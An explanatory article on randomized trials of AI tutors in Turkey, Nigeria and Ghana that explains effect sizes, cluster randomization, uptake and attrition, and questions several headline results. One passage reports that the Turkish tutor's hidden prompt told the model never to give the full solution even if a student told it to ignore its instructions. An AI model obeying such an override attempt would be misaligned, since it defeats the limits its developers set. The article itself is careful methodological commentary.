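# Why randomized trials of AI tutors give different results in different countries and settings

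## What a trial of an AI tutor measures

An LLM tutor is a chat program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to help someone learn. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested such a tutor in six weeks of after-school sessions for Nigerian secondary students. Students who won places scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test, mostly of English, than students who did not, a large gain for a school program. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that Turkish high school students who had practiced mathematics with a plain chatbot later got grades 17 percent lower without it than students who had never had it.

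Both programs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so the model's ability is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The remaining explanations are how each team set up the model and what each team measured.

### How a chat model becomes a tutor

If someone enters 3x + 5 = 20, a chat model will usually reply with x = 5 and the steps. That helps a person who needs the answer, but it is the wrong response to a student whose teacher set the equation as practice. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) attributes the problem to developers tuning these systems to present information by default, whereas a human tutor would get the student working.

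The easiest remedy is to write instructions into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it replies. A developer can add an instruction that the student never sees, such as "give one hint at a time and do not state the final answer." A design limit that keeps the tutor from giving away answers is called a guardrail. Users can also supply instructions. In Nigeria, the researchers used the free version of Microsoft Copilot without modifying it. Each session began with a prompt from a lesson guide that asked Copilot to act as a tutor and to use names and customs from southern Nigeria. The students then chatted freely while teachers walked around the room and kept them on task.

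A developer can also put course material in the prompt, such as the exercise, its correct solution, and the mistakes students usually make on it. Given the solution, the model doesn't have to work the problem out, which removes one source of wrong hints. The Turkish trial included both a plain chatbot and a tutor that gave hints. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the hint-giving tutor also used input from teachers.

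The most expensive route is further training, which changes the model. Google's team first paid contractors to pretend to be students and recorded the lessons. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that these conversations were too noisy to train on, so the team instead used synthetic dialogues that it generated with guidance from education experts. It later stopped training the model in one style of tutoring and trained it to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes. Experts preferred the resulting model to its rivals across a range of learning scenarios, with an average preference strength of 31 percent over OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13 percent over the Gemini model it started from. These preferences are evidence that the model behaves more like a tutor, but not that students learn more, since a student can learn nothing from a conversation that looks like excellent teaching.

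### Scores with the tutor and scores without it

In a hypothetical example, two groups of students practice on ten equations, one with a chatbot and the other with a textbook. A week later, both groups take a ten-question test without help.

| | Practice score | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 9 | 5 |
| Textbook group | 6 | 6 |

The chatbot group is three points ahead in practice and one point behind on the test. These results are consistent because the two columns measure different things. The practice score measures assisted performance, which is how well the student and the AI do together. The test score measures unassisted performance, which is how well the student does later without the AI, and the trials use this as their measure of learning. The most likely cause of results like these is outsourcing, in which students let the AI do the work that the exercise was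 meant to make them do. A student who pastes in an equation and copies out the answer gets the mark without practicing. The textbook students worked on all ten equations themselves, including the four they got wrong.

The Turkish result follows the same pattern. Grades during practice rose 48 percent with the plain chatbot, and the drop came only when the students worked without it.

Practice scores can mislead even when students don't copy answers. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a mastery rule in mathematics practice. The rule raised the share of students who got three answers right in a row, but did not by itself improve their performance on a delayed test. Practice scores can also understate learning. De Simone and colleagues wrote some of their prompts with what psychologists call "desirable difficulties" in mind. These are conditions that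 make practice harder and learning more durable, such as having to recall a rule before seeing it again. A tutor that used them well might well lower practice scores. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a report that students "did better with AI" unless they know whether the students still had the AI when their performance was measured.

### Standard deviations

Trials use different tests, so a gain of three points in one cannot sit beside a gain of three points in another. Researchers get around this by dividing the gain by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores among students:

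effect in SDs = (average with tutor − average without tutor) ÷ SD

Suppose a test has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score between 40 and 60. A tutor that lifts the average to 53 has an effect of 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. An effect of 0.1 SD is one point, which would move the same student to about the 54th percentile.

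These numbers are not small by the standards of education research. De Simone and colleagues cite a review of randomized trials in low- and middle-income countries in which the median effect on overall test scores was 0.10 SD.

The Turkish figure, "17 percent lower", is a percentage, so it can't be compared with "0.31 SD higher" without knowing the spread of scores. On the toy test, which has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, a 17 percent drop from the mean is 8.5 points, or 0.85 SD. On a test with the same mean and an SD of 25, it would be 0.34 SD.

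### Random assignment and clusters

When a school offers a tutor to everyone, the heavy users may end up with better grades even if the tutor has no effect, because keen students tend to both use it more and get better grades anyway. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) note in *One Click Away* that the most impressive results for learning software often come from a small minority who chose to use it a lot, which one critic has called the "5 percent problem."

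In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tutor. In Nigeria, 1,328 students signed up and a computerized lottery gave 657 of them places. Selection did not depend on who was keen, had a computer at home or had a good teacher, so on average the two groups match on all of these, and on things nobody thought to measure. The groups in any one trial can still differ by chance. The lottery winners in Nigeria had slightly better earlier exam scores, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for this.

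The comparison then measures the difference between having the tutor and being in the control condition, which is whatever the students without the tutor did instead. The Nigerian control students had no after-school sessions, so the 0.31 SD reflects three extra hours a week and a supervising teacher as well as the chatbot.

When a trial randomly assigns individual students, the treatment and control groups can mix within the same school. Some teachers in Nigeria let control students into the sessions, especially in the first weeks, which made it harder to compare the two groups. Many trials avoid this problem through cluster randomization, which randomly assigns whole classes, instructors or schools.

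The price is precision. Students in one class share a teacher, a timetable and a noisy corridor, so their scores rise and fall together, and the twenty-fifth student in a class adds much less information than a student from somewhere new. A standard formula gives the size of the loss. If each cluster has m students, and a share ρ of the variation in scores lies between clusters, then the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

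1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 1,000 students take the toy test, half of them have the tutor, and ρ is 0.2. If students are randomized individually, the margin of error on the tutor's effect (the usual 95 percent range) is about plus or minus 1.2 points. If 40 classes of 25 are randomized instead, the factor is 5.8 and the margin grows to about 3 points, so a true effect of 3 points, which would be a very good result, would be hard to distinguish from chance. With four schools of 250, the factor is about 51 and the margin is around 9 points. Even that is an underestimate, because four schools are too few to show how much schools usually differ. One school with an outstanding mathematics teacher could produce the whole result. Adding more schools would reduce the margin, but adding students to the same four schools would barely change it.

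Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned 53 grade groups in 18 Tennessee schools. They estimated a second-year effect of 0.084 standard deviations from 1,545 students, with a margin of uncertainty from roughly zero to 0.16. Because they considered 53 groups a modest number, they also recalculated the uncertainty with a resampling method suited to small numbers of groups and repeated the analysis leaving out one school at a time.

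### Assigned the tutor, or used it

Students who are given a tutor may not use it. How much they use it is called uptake. When uptake is low, the effect of offering students the tutor has to be distinguished from the effect of using it.

Suppose a lottery assigns half the students in a large trial to the tutor. Of those, 60 percent use it as planned and 40 percent never log in. Nobody in the control group has access. On the toy test, the averages come out like this:

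| | Assigned the tutor | Not assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Students who use it if offered (60%) | 58 | 53 |
| Students who ignore it if offered (40%) | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Everyone | 53 | 50 |

The intent-to-treat effect is the average difference between everyone assigned the tutor and everyone not assigned it, whether or not they used it. Here it is 53 − 50 = 3 points, or 0.3 SD. The treatment-on-the-treated effect is the estimated effect on students who used the tutor as planned. A researcher cannot read it off the table's top row, because in the control group nobody knows which students would have logged in. But if the tutor did nothing for those who ignored it, the whole 3-point gap must come from the 60 percent who used it:

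3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points, or 0.5 SD

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide for experimenters, works through the same division and states the assumption behind it, which is that being assigned makes no difference to people who do not take the treatment. The assumption would fail if, for example, teachers in the tutor classes had more time for the students who never logged in. Those students would gain as well, and 5 points would be too high.

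Comparing users with non-users inside the tutor group overstates the tutor's effect. In the table, the difference between them is 58 − 45.5 = 12.5 points, but the true effect is only 5 points, because users were already 7.5 points ahead before anyone logged in.

The right figure to use depends on the question. J-PAL's *Data analysis*, a guide from a research network that specializes in randomized evaluations, recommends the intent-to-treat effect for predicting what would happen if a program were rolled out, since some students will ignore it then too. The treatment-on-the-treated effect is closer to what a parent wants to know, but it depends heavily on what counts as use. Oreopoulos and Low divide their 0.084 SD by a participation rate of 61 percent and get about 0.14 SD. They count students as participants if they were still scheduled for the remedial sessions in which the tutor was available,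 but many students in those sessions rarely sent it a message. In Nigeria, nearly everyone assigned a place came at least once, but attendance averaged 72 percent. A yes-or-no measure of use would miss most of that variation, so De Simone and colleagues also estimated the gain per day attended, about 0.03 SD.

### The promise of a personal tutor

The hope that AI tutors might transform schooling rests on an older claim about human tutors. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations (SD), enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. The challenge, he wrote, was to find something nearly as effective that schools could afford. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted its AI tutor in 2023 with a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution" (sigma is the symbol for SD), and De Simone and colleagues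 also begin from Bloom. Paul von Hippel reviewed the evidence in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) and found that it came almost entirely from the dissertations of two of Bloom's students. Their experiments were good and the effect was real, but the experiments lasted three weeks and the tests covered only the unfamiliar topics the students had just studied, probability and cartography. The tutored students also got extra quizzes with feedback until they reached a high mark. A group that got the quizzes and feedback without a tutor gained 1.1 SD, which leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutoring.

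Later reviews put the average effect of human tutoring at around a third of a standard deviation (SD). A 1982 review had already reported 0.33 SD, and a 2020 review of 96 randomized studies reported 0.37 SD, with no study finding an effect as large as 2 SD. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among larger American programs evaluated with standardized tests from outside parties, the average was 0.21 SD for programs with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. The Nigerian program, with 657 students assigned, had an effect larger than 0.21 SD, but it was measured on a test that experts had written to go with the program, and tests tied closely to what a program taught tend to show larger effects than broad ones.

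## Turkey: a plain chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in high school mathematics

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial at one large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions on topics such as logic, probability and the equations of lines, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. The team posted the study as a working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, in July 2024, and the journal PNAS published it in 2025.

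In every session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved examples on the board. The students then worked through practice problems. Finally, they took a closed-book exam, without laptops, in which each problem resembled a practice problem. In one grade 11 session, for example, a practice problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and the exam asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Only the practice period differed between groups. Marks from both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

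### What each group had

Control students practiced with their textbook and course notes, without devices. This was ordinary supervised study, right after a review lesson, on problems that teachers had chosen to prepare them for the exam.

The other two groups had the same books and a laptop that opened directly to a chat program running GPT-4. A teacher and a staff member kept students off other websites. The students picked the problem they were working on and typed messages about it.

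One group used GPT Base, a program that looked and behaved much like ChatGPT. Its hidden prompt contained the problem and instructed the model to tutor the student through it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. The instruction to tutor had little effect, because GPT Base usually gave students the answer when they asked for it.

The third group used GPT Tutor, which had the same interface and a much longer prompt. In its general rules, the researchers instructed the model to wait until the student had shown some work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and to go no further than the next step. They also instructed it never to give the full solution, even if a student told it to ignore its instructions. If a student proposed an answer, the model was supposed to say whether it was right.

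Teachers wrote the rest of the prompt separately for each practice problem. They supplied one or more correct solutions, common student mistakes, and advice on how to respond to those mistakes. For the parallel-line problem, the prompt included the final equation, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. The teachers suggested starting with a question about the slopes of parallel lines and warned that some students would take the slope of the original line to be 2 instead of 2/3.

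Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor therefore withheld answers and had the correct answer to work from. Students got both features or neither, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

The team assigned whole classes to the three groups, using an algorithm that balanced the classes' characteristics and fit the timetable and the supply of 52 laptops. The randomness comes mostly from the school, which already assigned students to ordinary classes at random. It did not assign students to honors classes at random, so the team excluded honors classes from the main analysis. That left 839 students: 320 in the control group, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor.

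### Practice and exam results

Independent graders marked the papers against a rubric that teachers had designed. On a scale of 0 to 100, Bastani and colleagues estimated these differences from the control group, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Control average | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | +13.7 (3.1) | +36.1 (3.2) |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | −5.4 (2.2) | −0.4 (1.3) |

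A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Dividing these differences by the control averages gives a 48 percent rise in practice scores and a 17 percent drop in exam scores for GPT Base. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam scores about the same as the control group's. The problems were hard, and some came from university entrance exams, so control students earned less than a third of the marks. The 17 percent drop is therefore about five marks out of a hundred. Contractor and Reyes (2026) convert it to 0.19 SD in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*.

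The 95 percent range for the GPT Base loss runs from about 1 mark to about 10, and the estimate also depends on the method. Before the trial, the team registered a simple comparison of group averages, which gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or 11 percent. The 17 percent figure comes from a regression that adjusts for students' previous grades and for differences between teachers, graders, grade levels and sessions. Adding the honors classes raises the loss to 6.4 marks, while adjusting for survey answers about things like private tutoring lowers it to 4.1. All of these versions show a loss, so GPT Base students probably did worse, but the exact figure of 17 percent deserves less confidence than it usually gets.

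In five class sessions, students did not get the AI they were assigned, for reasons such as laptops arriving late. The estimates above include those sessions because they are intent-to-treat effects, and excluding the sessions barely changes the results.

Both programs also narrowed the spread of scores within classes during practice, as one would expect if weaker students gained most from the help. The team found no such narrowing on the exam.

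### Did students use the chatbot as a crutch?

Practicing with GPT Base could plausibly have hurt students in two ways. They may have used it as a crutch, copying its answers and missing the practice. Or they may have read its answers carefully and learned wrong methods, because GPT-4 in 2023 made many mistakes on these problems. The team favors the crutch explanation. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that teachers' struggles with copied homework had drawn the team to the question. Even so, co-author Alp Sungu said in an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the harm came as a surprise.

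The message logs fit the crutch explanation. Bastani and colleagues classified each student's first message about each problem. In the first session with GPT Base, 38 percent of these messages repeated the text of the problem, 29 percent asked for the answer, and only 8 percent asked for help. By the fourth session, the share asking for the answer had risen to 36 percent.

GPT Tutor students behaved differently. In the first session, 27 percent of their opening messages were attempts at an answer, and only 6 percent asked for one. They sent more messages per problem than GPT Base students and spent about two minutes longer on the program than the GPT Base average of 15.5 minutes per session. The team concludes that students learned to work with GPT Tutor more constructively over time, but the logs give this mixed support. Attempts at an answer fell to 8 percent in the second session and rose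 to 24 percent by the fourth. The clearer changes were that fewer students pasted in the problem and more sent a stock request, "can you help me figure out how to solve this problem?"

The logs are also difficult to use as evidence because GPT Tutor didn't give students solutions, so they had to write more messages whether or not they were thinking harder. The logs show that GPT Base students mostly asked for answers, but not that asking for answers caused the lower exam scores.

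The team also tested how often GPT-4 makes mistakes by asking GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51 percent of the time. In 42 percent of cases its method was wrong, and in 8 percent the method was right but the arithmetic was wrong. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, suggested in its coverage of the working paper that these errors may have contributed to the lower exam scores.

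Because each exam problem was paired with a practice problem, it is possible to check whether GPT-4's wrong answers misled students. If they did, the exam loss should be largest on problems whose paired practice problem GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

GPT-4's errors greatly affected scores during practice. GPT Base students were estimated to score 36 marks above the control group on a problem that GPT-4 always solved correctly, but about 9 marks below it on a problem where GPT-4's method was always wrong. The control group had only a textbook, so its advantage on such problems is hard to explain unless many GPT Base students were copying. Arithmetic slips also lowered scores about as much as wrong methods did, although a student who followed the working should have caught the slips more easily.

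The same errors had little detectable effect on the exam. Students scored an estimated 2.9 marks lower (standard error 4.0) on an exam problem when GPT-4's method was always wrong on the matching practice problem than when it was always right. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were not absorbing GPT-4's reasoning at all, whether it was right or wrong.

The same analysis estimates a loss of 3.5 marks on exam problems whose matching practice problems GPT-4 always solved correctly. The crutch explanation predicts such a loss, but the standard error is 2.7, so this estimate is also hard to distinguish from zero. At GPT-4's actual error rates, the estimates imply that about 3.5 marks of the total loss would have occurred even with a flawless chatbot, and about 2 marks were associated with GPT-4's mistakes. Copying is the better-supported explanation, but the mistakes may have contributed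 to the loss.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. If copying caused most of the loss in exam scores, though, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further and most of that loss would remain.

### What students believed they had learned

In a short survey after each exam, GPT Base students rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as control students did, although they had scored lower. GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance higher than control students did and found the practice more useful, but their scores were no higher. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

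The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base students offered about 2.2 minutes more than control students, and GPT Tutor students offered 3.7 minutes more. These offers may have been reasonable, since the AI would have raised their marks if they had been allowed to use it.

These beliefs don't show whether copying or bad answers caused the loss, because a student who had learned a wrong method would feel as confident as one who had copied. They suggest that students will not correct the problem themselves, since someone who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to use the chatbot differently. A school that relied on student surveys would conclude that GPT Tutor had worked better than the textbook.

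Students also misjudged their learning before chatbots. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared active classes with lectures in an introductory college physics course. Students learned more in the active classes but thought they had learned more from the lectures, according to meristem's summary for teachers, *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*. Students may take ease as a sign of learning, which would explain the results of both studies, since a chatbot makes practice very easy.

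Not all students make this misjudgment. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 American undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic, and tested everyone without it a week later. Access raised scores by 3.9 percentage points. Students with access guessed, on average, that it had raised their scores by 3.0 points, though many individual guesses may have been inaccurate. Students without access guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

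### What the trial leaves open

In this trial, "harm" means that GPT Base students ended the session behind students who had practiced with books. The students took no test before each session, so nobody knows how much any group learned from it, and the results do not show that the chatbot took away skills students already had.

The exam also came right after the practice, within the same 90 minutes. The loss might have faded once teachers returned to the topic, or it might have grown if students had practiced this way all year. Four sessions with an immediate exam cannot show whether either would have happened, or whether working through hints helps students remember more a month later.

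Grading the practice may have encouraged copying. The team graded it so that students would take the work seriously, but this also let students with GPT Base earn marks by copying answers. Students have less reason to copy when practice is ungraded, although they may also have less reason to practice.

The school was not typical, either. Among the students in the main analysis, 77 percent had two parents with college degrees and 62 percent had a private tutor. The team found no clear difference in the drop in exam scores between students with and without private tutors, but a single school provides little evidence about students who have neither tutors nor good teaching. Dolan also lists as limits that the study covered only mathematics and that chatbots were new at the time.

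### Why "no harm" is not a gain

GPT Tutor's exam result is often described as a success, and it was one compared with GPT Base. In the preregistered comparison, GPT Tutor students scored 2.8 marks higher on the exam than GPT Base students, a difference that Contractor and Reyes put at 0.18 SD. Students who are going to practice with a chatbot anyway are better off with one like GPT Tutor.

GPT Tutor produced no detectable benefit compared with textbooks and notes. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a paper about a campus AI tutor, explicitly warns against treating the result as a learning gain. The estimated effect is −0.4 marks, with a 95 percent range from a loss of about 3 marks to a gain of about 2 (roughly −0.11 to +0.08 SD). A small benefit is therefore possible, but one as large as the 0.31 SD in Nigeria is very unlikely for these students on this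 exam.

Students using GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than the control group, probably because of how the tutor was prompted. It confirmed correct answers and could supply the next step whenever a student was stuck, so a student could finish a problem by following hints without ever deciding what to do next. Students had to make those decisions alone on the exam. A tutor that gave fewer hints, or that followed each solved problem with a similar one to do unaided, might have done better. Sungu told Dolan that the team had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering."

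GPT Tutor also cost more than the textbook, because the school needed laptops, technical staff and teachers who could write out solutions and common mistakes for every problem. Students who practiced with it did about as well on the exam as those who practiced with books.

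## Nigeria and Ghana: supervised sessions with a chatbot tutor

In the Turkish trial, students with and without a chatbot practiced the same mathematics for the same amount of time. In two widely cited African trials, students with a chatbot also got extra hours of study with a teacher in the room, and control students did not. Both trials found large gains, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

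### An after-school session in Benin City

De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran their program in June and July 2024 in nine public schools in Benin City, in southern Nigeria. They chose schools that had computer labs. First-year senior secondary students, who are typically 15, had ten days to sign up, and 52 percent did. The volunteers had done slightly better than their classmates on the first-term exam and slightly worse on the second, so they were not clearly stronger students. A lottery decided which volunteers could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, two a week.

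About 30 students attended a typical session, with each pair sharing a computer. The topic came from the first-year English curriculum and matched what the students were covering in their regular classes. The teacher introduced it but did not give a lesson. The pairs entered the opening prompt, then asked Copilot questions, tried exercises and read its feedback on their answers. Teachers offered follow-up questions from the lesson guide and helped students recognize false statements from Copilot. At the end, the class discussed what they had learned and what they had found difficult.

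The prompts asked Copilot to help students reason toward an answer instead of supplying one. But unlike GPT Tutor in Turkey, Copilot had no hidden instructions from the researchers, so a pair could ignore the prompt and ask for the answer. Nobody knows how often pairs did this, because De Simone and colleagues left closer study of the conversations to future research.

Many students had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks, and power cuts and dropped internet connections interrupted the sessions. Students also missed sessions because of flooding, teacher strikes and after-school jobs, as De Simone and colleagues explained in a blog post. On average, students received about 13 of the 18 hours offered.

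Copilot was free, so the budget of about $31,700, or $48 per student, went to other expenses. The largest was $9,900 for developing the content of the sessions. Training the teachers cost $5,400, and benefits for the participating students cost $4,800. The team employed 55 teachers and monitors, including back-up staff.

### Results, and the students who missed the test

At the end of the program, students took a paper test that covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English. They also took their school's regular third-term English exam. The intent-to-treat effects, with standard errors in brackets, were:

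| | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|
| Whole final test | 0.31 (0.07) |
| English questions only | 0.24 (0.07) |
| Regular school exam in English | 0.21 (0.07) |

The paper's abstract gives the English effect as 0.23. The gains were larger for girls and for students with better earlier grades. De Simone and colleagues also equate the effects to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but this conversion depends on assumptions from outside the trial.

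The school exam is the best evidence that students learned English and not just the answers to the researchers' questions. The schools ran it independently, and it covered much more than the six weeks of sessions. The exam was on July 12, one day after the last session, and the team gave its own test on July 11 and 12, so the trial did not measure whether the gains lasted.

A bigger problem is that many students did not take the final test. Of the 657 students who won places, 422 (64 percent) took it, compared with 337 of 671 (50 percent) in the control group. The main estimates include only test-takers who also had an earlier exam score, which leaves 654 students, about half of those who entered the lottery.

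The lottery made the two groups alike at the start, but the students who turned up for the test may have differed. If the program encouraged weak students to take the test while similar students in the control group stayed home, the trial would understate the gain. The trial would overstate the gain if strong students in the control group skipped the test because the program had turned them away.

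De Simone and colleagues used Lee bounds to estimate how much the difference in turnout could matter. This method discards test-takers from the group with better turnout until the two groups have equal turnout. Discarding the highest scorers gives one estimate and discarding the lowest gives another, and the true effect should lie between them. The two estimates were 0.26 and 0.33 SD, which looks reassuring.

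However, those bounds are oddly close together. Evening out turnouts of 64 and 50 percent requires discarding about a fifth of the lottery winners who took the test. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top fifth lowers the average of the rest by about 0.35 SD, enough to erase the whole effect. The team tightened the bounds by taking students' schools into account, but it is hard to see how that could narrow them so much.

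In another check, the team gave more weight to test-takers who resembled the missing students. This lowered the effect to 0.27 SD on the whole test, 0.19 SD on English and 0.13 SD on the school exam. The school exam effect fell by about a third, although De Simone and colleagues describe the estimates as largely unchanged.

The result also depends heavily on one school. Idia College supplied a third of the students in the analysis, and without it the effect on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, with a 95 percent range from about zero to 0.32. Leaving out any other school gives an estimate between 0.29 and 0.36. Losing statistical power, which is the team's explanation for the drop, makes an estimate less certain but doesn't pull it toward zero. The effect at Idia College must have been around 0.6 SD to bring the average across all nine schools to 0.31. The program may have worked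 unusually well there, or chance or uneven turnout may have inflated the result. In either case, 0.31 SD is a poor estimate of the effect at a typical school in the trial.

None of this suggests an error in the calculations. *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that World Bank analysts reran the code on the original data and reproduced the paper's results.

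De Simone and colleagues projected that a full school year would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance, because students who attended more sessions gained more and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. The upper figure is larger than the 2 SD Bloom claimed for one-to-one human tutoring. The lottery decided who got a place but not how many sessions each student attended, and students from better-off families and students with better grades attended more often. The linear relationship between attendance and scores may therefore partly reflect these differences between students. Even without this problem, results from twelve sessions are weak evidence of what would happen over seventy-two.

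### What the Nigerian control students did instead

The team organized nothing for the control students in the after-school hours. Some may have studied, and others presumably went home or to work.

The estimated effects therefore combine the chatbot with about 13 hours of extra English practice, a partner, a trained teacher and a lesson guide. Three of the researchers wrote in the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* that they "cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone."

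They still think Copilot was central. They argue that human tutoring usually has little effect unless a tutor works with one student or a small group, so a teacher walking around a room of 30 is unlikely to have produced these gains alone. They add that tutoring programs elsewhere in the region tend to show much smaller effects, often with smaller groups and more hours. They also cite a review comparing trials of older learning software in El Salvador and China, which suggested that extra time is unlikely to be the main reason such software works in countries with weak public services.

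These arguments make it less likely that the teachers' presence explains the whole gain. They do less to rule out the possibility that ordinary practice would have produced much of it. Experts wrote the final test to follow the same curriculum as the sessions, and students took it as soon as the sessions ended. Thirteen hours of English workbook exercises on the same topics, with the same teacher, might also have raised scores. Comparisons with other tutoring programs cannot settle this, because those programs taught different students and used different tests.

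De Simone and colleagues argue that their estimates are, if anything, too low. Some control students got into the sessions, and lottery winners could pass on what they had learned to friends in the control group. Both would shrink the measured effect of the whole program, but neither helps to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the extra time. Separating them would require a third group of students with the same hours, teachers and topics but no chatbot. For future trials, the team proposes a similar group, which would get one-to-one tutoring from teachers without technology.

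### How Rori works

The Ghanaian trial tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp. Rising Academies, a network of schools based in Ghana, launched Rori in November 2022. Many West African families have no computer, but most have access to a basic phone, and a text conversation uses very little data.

Rori begins with a short test to find a student's level, which may be well below the student's grade. It then assigns one of more than 500 short lessons, each with a brief explanation and practice questions. A student who gets a question wrong receives feedback on that type of mistake. If the student continues to struggle, Rori gives a hint and then a worked solution. A statistical model uses the student's answers to estimate how well they know the skill, and Rori moves them to another lesson if the current one seems too hard.

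Very little of this requires a large language model, since software that chose exercises and gave prepared hints existed for decades before ChatGPT. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) write in *Effective and Scalable Math Support* that Rori also uses language models to interpret what students type and to hold short conversations that encourage students to think about their learning. They do not report how often students in the trial had such conversations.

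Later work on Rori suggests that students in the trial rarely, if ever, had conversations generated by a language model. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes a conversation of at most ten turns, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that students had before they started their mathematics. It was about "growth mindset", the idea that people become smarter through practice. The researchers first tried it in classrooms in December 2023 and released it in February 2024, months after the trial had ended. *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) also dates Rori's introductory conversations for new users to 2024.

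During the trial, then, Rori was probably closer to an adaptive workbook in a chat window than to Copilot. The result is better evidence about giving students practice on a phone, at their own level and with immediate feedback, than about generative AI, although people often cite it as evidence about the latter.

### The Ghanaian trial

Henkel and colleagues ran the trial in 11 Rising Academies schools. Two of the four researchers worked for Rising Academies. In five schools, students used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week. They had paper for working out answers, and teachers were available to help. Students in the other six schools had no access to Rori. Both groups continued their regular mathematics lessons.

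The sessions took place during a period that the schools normally set aside for extracurricular activities. Students with Rori therefore got up to an hour a week of mathematics that control students did not get, which raises the same problem as in Nigeria. The paper describes an eight-month program, but the tests took place in early February and late August 2023, so the extra time between them came to less than 30 hours. The exact amount is unknown because the researchers did not track attendance in detail.

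Students took the same 35-question test before and after the program. Its questions covered numeracy and algebra from grades 3 to 5. The averages were:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20.2 | 22.3 | 2.1 |
| Rori | 20.3 | 25.4 | 5.1 |

The difference in gains is 3 marks out of 35, which Henkel and colleagues convert to 0.36 SD. The test may have missed some progress, because some older students got every question right the first time and their scores could not rise.

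The trial enrolled students from grades 3 to 9, but the grade 9 students were preparing for national exams and missed the second test. That left 637 students, and about 478 of them took both tests. The students who dropped out had scored about two marks lower at the start than those who stayed. Henkel and colleagues argue that this should not affect the estimate because they measured each student's gain. That holds if similar students dropped out of both groups, which the researchers did not check. Rising Academies staff entered the test results, and the researchers saw only whether each answer was marked right or wrong.

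The most serious weakness is the small number of schools. The researchers assigned whole schools to the two groups, with an average of about 43 tested students per school, but compared the groups with a standard test that treats every student as a separate random assignment. From that test, they reported a probability of less than one in a thousand that chance alone would produce such a difference.

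The formula for cluster randomization gives a rough idea of how much this matters. From the first round of test scores, Henkel and two colleagues later calculated that ρ, the share of variation between clusters, was 0.09, a figure they used to plan a follow-up trial, which they registered in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024). The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of

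1 + (43 − 1) × 0.09 ≈ 4.8

and the standard error grows by the square root of that, about 2.2. The difference between the groups was 4.9 standard errors in the original analysis and becomes about 2.2. With only 11 schools, a result has to reach about 2.3 to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. The 95 percent range for Rori's effect runs from roughly zero to 0.7 SD.

This calculation is approximate, because gains could vary between schools by more or less than the first scores did. Rori probably helped, since an effect near the middle of that range is much more likely than one at either end. But the trial does not establish that the effect is close to 0.36.

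It is also a little unclear how randomly the researchers assigned the schools. Their paper describes the assignment as random, but it also recommends a "fully randomized" design for future studies. A later document, the AEA RCT Registry's *Pre-analysis plan for AEA Registry (03.12.2024)* (2024), describes an earlier assignment of Rising Academies schools in which the researchers paired each treatment school with a nearby control school. Pairing is a sensible way to make small groups comparable, provided chance decides which school in each pair gets the tutor.

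### Has anyone repeated the Rori result?

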